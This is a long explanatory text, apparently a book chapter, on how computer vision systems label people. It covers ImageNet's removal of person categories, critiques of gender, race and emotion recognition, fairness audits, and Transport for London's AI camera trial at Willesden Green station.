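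In 2009, the team had already removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "slur", but many insults carried no such warning. This time, Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students from four countries to mark every category on the list as offensive, sensitive or safe. Slurs and profanity counted as offensive. Sensitive labels were those that could offend if misapplied, such as a religion or a sexual orientation, and those with negative connotations, such as "thief". Yang and colleagues told the students to ignore whether a picture could show the category, and to reject a label whenever they were in doubt.

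They rejected 1,593 of the 2,832 categories, which held about 600,000 images, and kept 1,239.

Psychologists who study language have long asked people to rate a word's imageability, or how easily it calls up a mental image. Yang and colleagues next asked Mechanical Turk workers to do this for each of the 1,239 remaining categories, on a scale from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and averaged about nine ratings per category. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "cashier" 4.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20. The median was 2.60. After looking through the results, the curators set the threshold at 4, which only 158 categories reached.

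| Step | Categories left | Images left |
|---|---|---|
| Original person categories | 2,832 | about 1,177,000 |
| After removing unsafe labels | 1,239 | about 577,000 |
| After removing scores below 4 | 158 | about 134,000 |

About 94% of the categories were gone. But imageability ratings don't measure quite what a vision dataset needs. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, although a photograph of a woman doesn't show whether she has siblings. Yang and colleagues suggest that raters were thinking of their own daughters and sisters. Unfamiliar words, by contrast, scored too low. "Cotter", a word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36.

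The screening also shows how hard it is to apply a rule about sensitive categories consistently. The instructions gave "woman" as an example of a sensitive label because it classifies people by gender, but the curators kept "mother", "daughter" and "bridegroom", which also imply a gender. They rejected gender as a label but still assumed that anyone could picture it. "Male person" was one of 20 questions with known answers that they used to check whether raters were paying attention, and the expected score was 5.

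### Why a model can recognize people nobody can picture

Yang and colleagues found that a standard network, ResNet34, was less accurate on the rejected categories than on those they kept. They used 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 images each, training the network on 700 images per category and testing it on 200 others. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories with an imageability of 4 or more, and 53.0% of the time for the rejected categories, which scored below 4. The correlation between a category's imageability and the network's accuracy was 0.23.

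The correlation between imageability and accuracy is weak. Its square is about 0.05, so differences in imageability account for roughly 5% of the variation in accuracy. Even on categories that people had rated as hard to picture, the network was right 53.0% of the time, about 75 times the 0.7% expected from guessing at random among 143 categories.

"Ancient" is the clearest example. WordNet defines it as a person who lived in ancient times. Raters gave it 2.5, but the network identified it with 89% accuracy. Search engines had returned pictures of ancient artifacts for the word, some with no person in them, and workers approved the pictures, sometimes without reading the definition. Statues and pottery have distinctive colors and shapes, so the network could easily separate them from gymnasts and cashiers. The test images came from the same collection, so labeling a picture of an artifact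 "ancient" counted as correct.

Pictures in the category "Bahamian" mostly show people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines tend to return the most distinctive pictures for a word, and the workers who label pictures agree most readily about these. A model trained on them may score well at recognizing Bahamians when it has only learned to recognize a costume. High accuracy therefore can't show that a category is visible unless the test pictures come from another source and someone has independently checked who belongs to the category.

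Low accuracy isn't conclusive either. "Bridegroom" scored 5.0 for imageability, but the network got only 40% of its pictures right. This was mostly because WordNet has two nearly identical entries for the word, one for a man who has recently married and one for a man taking part in his own wedding.

### What "safe" meant, and what ImageNet offers now

The curators called a label safe only if its wording did not seem offensive, and they warned that this did not make it "possible, useful, or ethical" to infer the label from a picture. In a post on the project's website, Yang and colleagues said that a system that identifies swimmers to keep them safe might be justified, but that anyone classifying people has to consider each application separately. The graduate students who screened the labels could not do this, because they judged the words without knowing what anyone would use them for.

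In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that the full dataset on its website no longer included the rejected person categories. The 1,000 competition categories stayed the same. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, distributes a copy of the cleaned release and lists 19,167 categories for it, 2,674 fewer than before.

Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, examined the 158 person categories that remained and found many that still fail the curators' own standard. "Friend" and "stranger" describe a relationship to someone outside the picture. "President" and "ex-president" depend on the date, and all the presidents pictured were Americans who had since left office. "Rapper" contained only pictures of Black men. Some pictures had more than one label, so 25,593 pictures from removed categories were still in the dataset under another label. Some pictures from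 "lover", for instance, remained under "bosom".

The repair also reached few users. Luccioni and Crawford found that only one of 65 published models trained on the large version of ImageNet used the cleaned release, although 20 of them came out after it. Others used the 2011 version or copies that Google and Microsoft had made for themselves. The 65 include many variants of the same few designs, so the exact proportion means little, and the survey stops in 2023. Image models have since shifted to learning mostly from captions collected from the web, which a later section discusses. But the finding is still a warning for anyone who plans to fix a label set after publishing it, since other people keep the copies they have already downloaded.

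Luccioni and Crawford draw a stronger conclusion, that labeling a person's identity from an image is inherently wrong because it assumes a fixed, visible essence. This seems right for "stranger" and "daughter", but it is much less convincing for "scuba diver", which can simply mean someone wearing diving equipment in the water. Describing what someone is doing or wearing requires fewer assumptions than describing what they are. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar change when they ask whether "basketball player" would be better as "person interacting with a basketball".

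### Gender

Gender, race and emotion labels are everyday words, and software companies have sold systems that detect all three. People disagree about where the boundaries between the categories should be and whether a face can show which category someone belongs to, so deleting the odd labels can't fix the problem.

Automatic gender recognition is software that assigns a gender to a face. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined 58 papers on it, published in leading journals and conferences between 1995 and 2017, and looked for three assumptions: that there are only two genders, that a person's gender can't change, and that it shows in the body. More than 90% of the papers treated gender as binary and more than 70% treated it as unchangeable, according to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*. Among papers specifically about gender,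 over 80% treated it as purely physical.

These assumptions don't fit transgender people, whose gender differs from the sex recorded at their birth, or non-binary people, who are not simply men or women. Keyes points out that the papers rarely explain what problem the software is meant to solve. One proposed use is an alarm that sounds when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom. If the software labeled a trans woman male, the alarm would sound when she entered the women's bathroom, and better cameras would not help her.

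*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) reviewed ten commercial services and tested five of them on 2,450 photos of faces from Instagram. The people in the photos had stated their own gender in a hashtag, such as #woman, #transman or #agender. The services' gender labels were right for about 98% of the photos tagged #woman or #man, about 70% of those tagged #transman, and none of those of non-binary people.

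The services could output only "male" or "female", so their accuracy on everyone else had to be zero, regardless of training data or image quality. For trans men, a correct label was available, and better training might have raised accuracy somewhat. But that would have required collecting more pictures of trans people and labeling them as such, which many of them would have good reason to refuse.

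Adding a third label would not do much for non-binary people either. They have no particular look, so a model could only learn a stereotype, much as it learned to associate Bahamians with costumes. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019), Scheuerman's team proposes that companies drop gender labels altogether and use specific ones such as "long hair" or "make-up".

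This replaces a proxy label with descriptive ones, which work nearly as well for photo search. A customer could still treat everyone with long hair as a woman, but would have to make that inference openly instead of buying it from the vendor.

The best case for keeping gender labels comes from research on representation. Someone who wants to know whether an image search for "programmer" returns mostly men needs a way to count the men, and how people appear to viewers may be what matters for a stereotype. "Most viewers would take this person for a man" is a claim about viewers, which a survey can check. It is a mistake for software to present that perception as the person's actual gender.

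In 2020, Google's image-labeling service stopped labeling people "man" or "woman" and used "person" instead. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender classification from its face service. Amazon kept its male or female prediction but noted in its documentation that the prediction is about appearance, not identity. Researchers have changed more slowly. Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024), in *From language to algorithm*, found that only seven of 50 papers on face and gender recognition considered trans or non-binary people.

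### Race

The same race label may also cover different people in different datasets. UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces, labels each person White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Its documentation puts Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern people under "Others", but creators of a dataset without that category have to place them elsewhere or leave them out. Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) reviewed face databases in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* and found that creators rarely explained where their race and gender categories came from or how annotators had applied them.

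*One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) tested whether racial categories are obvious enough that everyone applies them alike. Khan and Fu took four face datasets, all meant for research on fairness and all using roughly the same categories: Black, White, South Asian and (East) Asian. They trained a separate network on each dataset, assuming that a network learns whatever rule the dataset's annotators followed. Then they had all four networks label the same faces.

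On average, each network did better on unseen faces from its own dataset than on those from the other three, although two of the four did slightly better on at least one of the others.

| Training dataset | Accuracy on its own faces | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |

All of these are far above the 25% that guessing would give, so the datasets clearly share a good deal. To see where they part ways, Khan and Fu measured how much the four networks agreed with each other, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

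$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the share of pairs of networks that give a face the same label, averaged over all the faces, and $P_e$ is the share that would match by chance. If 80% of pairs match and 25% would match by chance, kappa is 0.55 divided by 0.75, or about 0.73. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Agreement averaged 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu suspected that agreement was highest for Black faces because the datasets used a narrower definition of who is Black, not because they handled those faces best. To test this, they collected faces from eight ethnic groups, two for each broad category.

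| Region | Group with high agreement | Group with low agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| East and Southeast Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |

The pattern suggests that a dataset can have equal numbers of faces in each category and still leave out most of the variety within those categories. An audit might then report that a product works equally well for Black and White people even though the test set's "Black" faces include hardly any Ethiopians. Each group had only 27 to 49 faces, and Khan and Fu picked the groups for being far apart, so the figures are more useful as a warning than as estimates for whole populations.

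Khan and Fu's explanation for the disagreement is also less certain than the disagreement itself. The annotators of the four datasets might have followed different rules, or the same rules on different sorts of faces. To test this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a network on each part. Networks from the same dataset mostly agreed with each other more than networks from different datasets did, even though each had much less training data, so they conclude that the annotators' rules conflict.

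But three random parts of one dataset also share the same photographers, sources and gaps, so networks trained on them would probably make the same mistakes on unfamiliar faces however the annotators had labeled them. The advantage was also small, between 0.02 and 0.07 on the kappa scale. Whatever the cause, "Asian" in one dataset is not interchangeable with "Asian" in another, so the cause makes little difference to someone choosing a dataset.

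Better definitions could make the datasets agree but not make them right, because the lines between races differ between countries and have changed over time. Khan and Fu note that a person who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. *Excavating AI* describes how apartheid South Africa sorted people by "appearance and general acceptance or repute". Officials reclassified many of them, some more than once, so even a government with full legal authority over the categories could not apply them consistently.

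### Emotion

With emotion, the usual objection to the categories is scientific. The standard label set has six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), often with "neutral" as a seventh label. It goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued from the late 1960s onward that people everywhere show these basic emotions with the same facial expressions. In the best-known study, Ekman and Wallace Friesen read short stories to members of the Fore people in New Guinea, who had had little contact with outsiders, and asked them to pick the matching face from a few photographs. The Fore participants mostly picked the faces the researchers had predicted.

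JAFFE, a 1998 dataset used by many developers of emotion recognition, labels faces as happy, sad, surprised, angry, disgusted, afraid or neutral. Its pictures show ten Japanese women making these expressions on request. As *Excavating AI* points out, an "angry" picture shows a woman imitating anger. A model can learn to identify the imitation almost perfectly, but we can't tell from its score on these pictures whether it can identify real anger.

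*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on whether anyone can infer emotions from faces. It examined how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how often people who make that face feel the emotion. The review found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only around 30% of the time, by Barrett's account. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

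Both halves matter because software could detect every scowl without error and still be poor at detecting anger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a camera observes 1,000 moments in an office and someone is angry in 50 of them. If people scowl in 30% of the angry moments and 10% of the other 950, there are 15 angry scowls and 95 others. Only 14% of the scowls (15 of 110) come from anger, and the software misses 35 of the 50 angry moments.

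The review also questions the method behind the older studies. People who must pick one of a few faces to match a story have little chance to show that they see things differently. When Gendron and colleagues (2014) asked Himba people in Namibia to sort photographs of posed expressions into piles however they liked, the piles mostly did not match the six emotions.

The basic-emotion view still has defenders, and newer evidence partly supports them. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen et al., 2021) used a neural network to analyze six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar situations, such as weddings or sports events, across a dozen world regions. That is hard to explain if expressions are only local custom. However, the network learned its labels from English-speaking raters in India, so the study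 shows when people make faces that those raters would call "triumph" or "awe", not what the people in the videos felt. An average over millions of videos is also weak evidence of what one employee feels at a given moment, which is what most buyers of emotion recognition want to know.

A careful annotator can label a face "smiling" or "scowling" because those words describe what is visible, but "happy" and "angry" are proxies for emotion that are unreliable in many of the settings where people would pay to use them. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific consensus as a reason for retiring emotion recognition from its face service in 2022. The European Union has since banned inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions.

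### The audit dilemma

Without disputed categories, nobody can tell whether a system treats people equally, because one overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups, as with wheelchair users in traffic data. This counts against leaving those categories out, despite the seemingly strong case so far for doing so.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament. The worst misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The publicity led to improvements. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the companies about a year later, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 1.5%, and IBM's from 35% to 17%. But the audit scored the classifiers by sorting everyone into male and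 female, so it could not have detected what Scheuerman and colleagues found, and the companies had improved at a task that its critics think they should not attempt.

Yang and colleagues faced the dilemma as curators. They had workers record the apparent gender, skin color and age of people in 13,900 ImageNet pictures. On average, only 6.2% of the pictures in a category showed someone with dark skin, though the share was 66.4% for "rapper". Publishing the labels would have let other researchers measure error rates for each group. It would also have attached strangers' guesses, some of them bound to be wrong and hurtful, to identifiable people who never agreed to be in the dataset.

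They decided to keep the labels private and planned an online tool that would provide a balanced selection of pictures, such as equal numbers of male and female programmers. The tool would discard a random tenth of the smaller group's pictures to make it harder to work out the label of any picture it left out. They acknowledge that nobody outside could evaluate a model's errors by group. The compromise is therefore poor for auditing, though reasonable for building training data.

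After critics showed that IBM's software worked badly on darker faces, the company released *Diversity in Faces*, a set of almost a million photos from Flickr with measurements of skin tone, facial symmetry and head shape. The people in the photos had not consented to being included or measured. *Excavating AI* compares the head measurements to nineteenth-century race science and notes that the dataset still labeled people as either male or female.

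### Whose label should an audit use?

Auditors can avoid part of the dilemma by deciding which fact about a person they need, because disputed words like "race" and "gender" usually cover several. These words can refer to how a person would identify themselves, how strangers would classify them, or physical features that affect how light reaches the camera. Each can matter for a different kind of harm.

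Discrimination often depends on how other people see someone. Khan and Fu cite researchers who argue that auditors can't ignore racial categories, because people are harmed according to the race others believe them to be. An auditor who wants to know whether guards respond differently to Black passengers may therefore want strangers to label the passengers' race. But strangers' labels of gender would be useless for finding out whether software misgenders people. If the annotator and the model both label a trans woman as male, the audit counts the model's label as correct, and only her own answer can reveal the mistake.

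Strangers' guesses can also hide differences between groups when they are merely careless. Suppose two groups are the same size, a face detector fails on 20% of one and 5% of the other, and annotators assign a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured failure rates are then 17% and 8%, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 9.

For problems with cameras and lighting, skin tone is closer to the cause than race, and a computer can measure it. Yang and colleagues used categories derived from a dermatological scale, the individual typology angle:

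$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

$L^*$ is the lightness of the skin on a scale from 0 to 100, and $b^*$ is how yellow it is. A lightness of 65 and a yellowness of 15 give an angle of 45 degrees, which dermatologists call "light". The measurement is objective, but on an ordinary photograph it measures the image rather than the skin itself. If the same person stands in slightly dimmer light and the lightness drops to 57, the angle falls to 25 degrees, which is "tan", two groups darker. The scale also ignores how red the skin is, so Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) proposed adding a measure of hue. Skin tone also can't replace race as a category where race is what matters, since measuring skin tone would not have shown that the four datasets had trouble with Filipinos.

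Newer datasets instead ask people to describe themselves. Luccioni and Crawford point to Meta's *Casual Conversations*, whose participants agreed to take part, were paid, and gave their own age and gender. The most thorough example is Sony's FHIBE, a dataset for testing whether vision models are fair (Xiang et al., 2025, *Nature*). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, who reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, were paid, and can withdraw their consent.

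The results suggest that self-reported labels can help diagnose a model's errors. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and because FHIBE also records many visible features, Xiang and colleagues could trace part of the difference to the greater variety of these people's hairstyles. They needed the pronoun labels to find the problem and the hairstyle labels to help explain it. A developer can then improve how the model handles varied hairstyles without building a model that outputs anyone's gender.

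Self-report also has limits. Someone still has to write the list of answers, and a person from Brazil may find an international list of ancestries as foreign as the workers in Venezuela found their American one. Asking and paying people is expensive, so the datasets are small. If a group has only 20 members, each person on whom a model fails adds five percentage points to its error rate for that group, and auditors are often most worried about the smallest groups. People in danger because of their identity may also decline, for good reason, to state it, which leaves them out of the audit.

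A sensible default is to use disputed categories in test data but not in the product itself. Self-reported labels seem best for testing whether a system fails the people in a group, strangers' judgments for studying discrimination based on how people look to others, and measured skin tone for finding problems with the camera. The categories still reflect value judgments, but people can revise them in the test data without changing how the product labels anyone.

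### Describing people who can't be asked

Omitting gender and race by default fails when a system's purpose is to describe people, as with software that describes pictures aloud for blind users. A sighted person looking at the same pictures usually forms an impression of everyone's gender and race. Omitting this information protects the people pictured from wrong labels, but blind users then learn less than sighted people do.

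Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, studied how Facebook handled this conflict in its automatic image descriptions, which left out race and gender. They compared Facebook's approach with that of museums, where staff write descriptions by hand, often know who the sitter is, and can discuss whether race matters to the work. Software lacks that knowledge and can't hold that discussion. Describing only skin tone and hair may not avoid the problem, because listeners may still guess the person's race, with less evidence to go on. Hanley and colleagues found no easy solution.

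Blind users also differ on whether image descriptions should mention race and gender. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen reader users who were people of color, non-binary or transgender. They often wanted to know the race and gender of people in pictures, especially when it was relevant to the conversation, but many had also been misdescribed themselves.

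Microsoft faced the same tension in 2022, when it withdrew gender, age and emotion labels from general sale but said it would keep these features for controlled accessibility uses, including Seeing AI, its app for blind people. This is defensible because misdescribing a person to one listener usually does less harm than wrongly setting off an alarm at a bathroom door. But Microsoft still has to choose the categories for the features it keeps.

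## Turning "suspicious behavior" into something a camera can detect

A designer who drops the label "suspicious" still has to tell the software what to look for. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, had to do this for a trial at Willesden Green station in northwest London. From October 2022 through September 2023, software analyzed live images from the station's cameras and sent alerts to supervisors. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes the trial as the organization's first use of AI to detect behavior on live footage and alert staff.

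The idea came from Virgin Media O2, a telecoms company that had already tried a similar system with Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway lines. TfL chose Willesden Green because it has many passengers and few staff.

### From 77 ideas to 30 triggers

The project team started with 77 possible uses and gave 33 of them a high or medium rating. After discussions with station staff and specialists, it kept 11. The team turned these broad headings into 30 triggers, rules that make the system raise an alert or, in a few cases, only record the event for later analysis.

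| Heading | What the software looked for |
|---|---|
| Safeguarding | Sitting on a bench for over 10 minutes; loitering in a "safeguarding area" for over 10 minutes; loitering in the ticket hall for over 15 minutes; standing over the yellow line for over 30 seconds; leaning over the platform edge |
| Crime and antisocial behavior | Raised arms; weapons; smoking or vaping; unfolded bikes and e-scooters |
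| Injured and unwell | A person on the floor |
| Mobility assistance | Wheelchairs; prams; excessive luggage |
| Stranded customers | Someone unable to get in or out, or stuck at the top or bottom of the stairs |
| Unauthorized access | Entering an unused platform; passing the barrier at a platform's end |
| Person on track | A person or an animal on the track |
| Hazards | Wet floors; litter |
| Unattended items | A bag left alone; an animal without a lead |
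| Fare evasion | Jumping over or crawling under a gate; following someone through; walking through an open gate without tapping a card |
| Crowd movement | Counts of people entering and leaving |

According to TfL's data protection assessment, one aim of the trial was to find "vulnerable customers", meaning people who might be lost, not moving or stuck. A camera can't detect that someone is lost, so the trial used a sign that it could detect, which was someone sitting on a bench for ten minutes.

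The team also had to produce examples of the behavior the software was meant to detect. Staff spent many days acting out events such as falls on the stairs, and a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station outside opening hours. The models therefore learned partly how people imitate these events, as emotion recognition models do when they are trained on posed faces.

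### How aggression became raised arms

TfL originally wanted to detect "acts of aggression" but did not have enough training data, so it changed the trigger to "arms raised", which it described as "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". TfL still listed the trigger under crime and antisocial behavior in its results, as "Arms raised, acts of aggression", with 66 alerts.

The change made detection much easier. Anyone can check from the footage whether a person's arms are up, and staff can raise their arms for the camera as often as the engineers need. But a proxy is useful only if it often accompanies what the designer wants to detect and seldom appears without it, and TfL gave no figures for how often either happens. Staff reported no workplace violence at the station during the trial, so the 66 alerts are no evidence that the trigger can detect attacks on staff. They are also weak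 evidence that it can't, since there may have been no attacks to detect and TfL's counts include its own simulations.

In *Test tube*, an article about the trial for The House magazine, journalist James O'Malley calls using raised arms as a stand-in for aggression a clever workaround and "good enough", but reports that people sometimes trigger alerts just by raising their arms. His example of why raised arms go with violence is someone surrendering, who would be the victim. The same alert could therefore point to an attacker, the person being attacked or someone waving to a friend, and the system would miss a man who makes threats with his hands in his pockets. A supervisor who reads "acts of aggression" next to the picture might approach the wrong person.

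TfL found a second use for the trigger. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise their arms to alert the supervisor. This makes more sense, because staff can agree in advance what the gesture means. But it would be unwise to rely on it, because supervisors did not have to use the dashboard and some acknowledged alerts hours or days late.

TfL could have renamed the "aggression" alert "arms raised" and moved it out of the crime heading without any technical work. Supervisors would then have known exactly what the software had found.

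### Ten minutes on a bench

Someone also had to choose the time limits, even though they look more objective than "aggression". TfL's safeguarding specialists helped set the limits for that heading, and some of them reflected how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network. That is a good reason to pay attention to people who stay on a platform for a long time, but it doesn't determine whether the limit should be five minutes or fifteen.

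Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 people a year sit on a platform bench for more than 5 minutes, 2,000 for more than 10 and 300 for more than 15. Four of them are at risk of suicide, and staff have more time to reach those four if the camera sends its alert after a shorter time.

| Limit | Alerts a year | People at risk reached in time | Alerts per person reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 40,000 | 4 | 10,000 |
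| 10 minutes | 2,000 | 3 | about 670 |
| 15 minutes | 300 | 1 | 300 |

Cutting the limit from 10 minutes to 5 would reach one more person and produce 38,000 more alerts, nearly all of them about people who are early, tired or reading. Whether the change is worth it depends on how much the extra monitoring matters compared with the chance of saving a life.

The effect of a stricter limit also depends on how many staff there are. The real safeguarding triggers produced more than 4,500 alerts, including 2,194 for the yellow line and 1,953 for the benches, and staff acknowledged 36% of them. Under those conditions, a stricter limit might reach fewer people at risk, because staff would overlook more of the alerts that matter.

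Detection depended on place as well as time. The old cameras were so poor that for most triggers TfL had to draw "regions of interest" on the picture, and the software was unlikely to detect anything outside them. Someone who stood still for ten minutes could be flagged as loitering in one part of the platform but not a few meters away.

Loitering has no standard definition. In a 2007 research benchmark filmed at an airport, a person is loitering after 60 seconds, while a passenger in the Willesden Green ticket hall could wait 15 minutes before the word applied. Commercial camera software often leaves the choice to the buyer, who draws an area on the screen and enters a time limit. Two stations with the same product can therefore define loitering differently, so a report that gives only the number of "loitering" alerts is hard to interpret.

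The time a person spends in one place is an even weaker sign of what security staff call hostile reconnaissance, or scouting a place before an attack. The term depends on the person's purpose, and someone scouting a station may stand around for twenty minutes just as someone waiting for a friend might.

Governments sometimes write definitions too. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011) is a collection of videos for testing whether camera software meets the British government's requirements. It comes with written definitions for scenarios such as a parked vehicle, a doorway under surveillance and a "sterile zone". Buyers can use a shared definition to compare two products on the same task, but that task may not be the one a particular station needs.

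### Alerts that were correct but unwanted

Several of TfL's problems came from software that had detected just what the team had asked for.

"Person on floor" was a priority for staff. It detected several passengers who had fallen and needed help, as well as people sitting with their legs over the platform edge and rough sleepers and beggars at the station's two entrances. TfL says early alerts let staff monitor these situations remotely and provide "care and assistance". But homeless people appeared on the dashboard because of a trigger meant for the injured and unwell, and it was up to the supervisor whether they got help.

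The software raised a fare evasion alert when someone followed another person through a gate. Alerts rose sharply during school travel hours because the software correctly detected parents going through with their children. Children under 11 travel free on the Underground with an adult, so many of these families had probably done nothing wrong. TfL then set the model to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. This uses height as a proxy for age, so a tall ten-year-old could presumably still cause an alert.

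TfL switched some triggers off. The software could not distinguish an unfolded folding bike from an ordinary one, or an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and bikes and scooters accounted for 644 of the 720 alerts under crime and antisocial behavior. TfL disabled the litter detector, which it called "very accurate", because staff found its alerts about newspapers and paper cups so frustrating. It also stopped monitoring one of the platform-end gates, where the system correctly reported a person every time a train driver walked through after emptying a train.

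The system produced more than 44,000 alerts. It sent about 19,000 of them, or roughly 55 a day, to supervisors, who acknowledged over 60% of those they received. Most of the unsent alerts concerned fare evasion, which TfL had agreed not to report to station staff because confronting passengers could lead to violence.

TfL also reports that staff recorded only 1% of alerts as "invalid". Supervisors could mark an alert as "valid (action required)", "valid (no action required)" or "invalid", and the last option was for cases where the software had failed to match TfL's own definition. An alert for a correctly detected paper cup was therefore valid, and so was one for a passenger stretching, because their arms were raised. The 1% mostly measures whether the software followed its definitions and is little evidence of whether the definitions were any good.

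The 1% figure is probably too low even as a measure of that. TfL says the bike and scooter models generated high numbers of false alerts. If half of those 644 alerts were false, the false ones alone would make up 1.7% of everything sent to supervisors. Some staff may have marked false alerts as needing no action, or ignored them. TfL also classed the alerts about parents and children as "invalid", although the software had correctly described what they did, so the category mixed wrong detections with unwanted ones.

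### Who could change the list

Willesden Green's staff influenced the triggers. Nas Ali, a customer service manager there, helped define them, and more than 20 supervisors attended briefings where they could ask questions. Night staff already knew who was in the building while the station was closed, so they asked TfL to turn off every trigger except "person on track" during those hours, and TfL did. TfL also promised not to use the system to discipline employees or measure their performance. After talks with the trade unions, it made using the dashboard voluntary.

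Passengers had no comparable influence. TfL's list of people it consulted includes its own employees and union representatives but no passengers. In the data protection assessment, TfL answered "None" to the question of how much control people would have over their data, explaining that the cameras cover large areas. It accepted that passengers might not expect this kind of analysis and planned to put up notices. Passengers had a legal right to object, but TfL thought an objection was unlikely to succeed.

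This may help explain which triggers survived. Staff annoyed by litter alerts could complain to the people running the trial. Passengers who sat on a bench for eleven minutes usually had no way of knowing they had caused an alert, so the bench trigger could produce almost 2,000 alerts without a complaint from passengers. In France, by contrast, a decree fixed the eight events that cameras could look for, which at least made the list public in advance.

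### Help and surveillance from the same cameras

The case for TfL's triggers is strongest where someone's life may be in danger. A supervisor can't watch every camera, and a passenger who has fallen onto the track may have only minutes. In January 2025, the rail safety investigator revealed that four Jubilee line trains had run over a man who died on the Underground, according to BBC News' *TfL aims to use more AI to improve platform safety*. TfL's report describes staff going to help after the system detected people on the track or in areas closed to the public. Supervisors also responded to more than 300 alerts by making an extra announcement telling passengers to stand behind the yellow line.

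The evidence that this made passengers safer is weak, though. TfL doesn't compare the station's injuries during the trial with those before it or at similar stations. It counted announcements, which don't show whether any accidents were prevented. The trial also covered only one station, Willesden Green, and one year may be too short to show any effect on events as rare as suicides.

Civil liberties groups object to this kind of monitoring partly because it analyzes everyone, including the great majority who need no help and have broken no rule. They also worry about how it might be used next. O'Malley, who is broadly enthusiastic about the technology, similarly says there is no technical reason why such cameras couldn't identify people by their faces or look for political symbols.

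The trial supports this worry to some extent, because the consequences of being flagged for fare evasion became much more serious while the trigger stayed almost the same. The trial's original principles included blurring all faces, and TfL first planned to record fare evasion only for analysis. When TfL extended the trial for another six months, it unblurred the faces of people flagged for fare evasion so that inspectors could link several incidents to one person and prepare a prosecution. TfL's privacy team approved the change and updated the assessment, and inspectors still needed a witness statement from an employee. In the end, station staff submitted too few reports to build a single case.

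TfL's next projects seem to divide between detecting objects and identifying people. At Custom House, a Docklands Light Railway station in east London, it has tested software meant to detect objects on the rails while ignoring trains. That label is about as descriptive as a label can be, and applying it requires no theory about anyone's intentions. TfL also announced that British Transport Police would use live facial recognition in one of its stations for the first time on August 11, 2026, at Victoria. This technique compares faces with a list of people the police are looking for, so it avoids defining suspicious behavior, but someone must still decide who belongs on the list.

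### Learning what is usual

A station can't list everything that might go wrong in it. Anomaly detection tries to avoid the need for a list by learning what normally happens and flagging departures from it. In one common design, engineers train a neural network called an autoencoder on footage of ordinary days. The network compresses each clip into a much smaller set of numbers and then tries to rebuild the clip from them. It gets good at rebuilding what it has often seen, such as people walking, and usually does worse with anything unfamiliar. The size of the mistake is the anomaly score:

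$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the original clip and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt one. The formula squares the difference between the two at every pixel and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the system raises an alert.

A system that flags rare events can react to things nobody thought of, such as a burst pipe or a collapsing ceiling. But it can also raise false alarms, since rare events are often harmless, and miss harmful behavior that is common, as it often is.

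TfL's own figures make a good example. Its system recorded over 26,000 apparent fare evasions in 11 months and 59 wheelchairs in the whole trial. The station had about 25,000 entries and exits a day before the pandemic. At that rate, there was one apparent fare evasion for roughly every 320 people who passed through and one wheelchair for every 155,000. Some anomaly detectors score an event by how improbable it is:

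$$s = -\log_2 p$$

Each extra point means that the event is half as likely. Fare evasion would score about 8.3 and a wheelchair about 17.2. A detector that flagged everything above 10 would flag every wheelchair user and miss every fare dodger. The counts are rough because they include simulations and some families. A real detector would score shapes and movements rather than labeled events, but it would have the same problem because nothing in the calculation represents harm.

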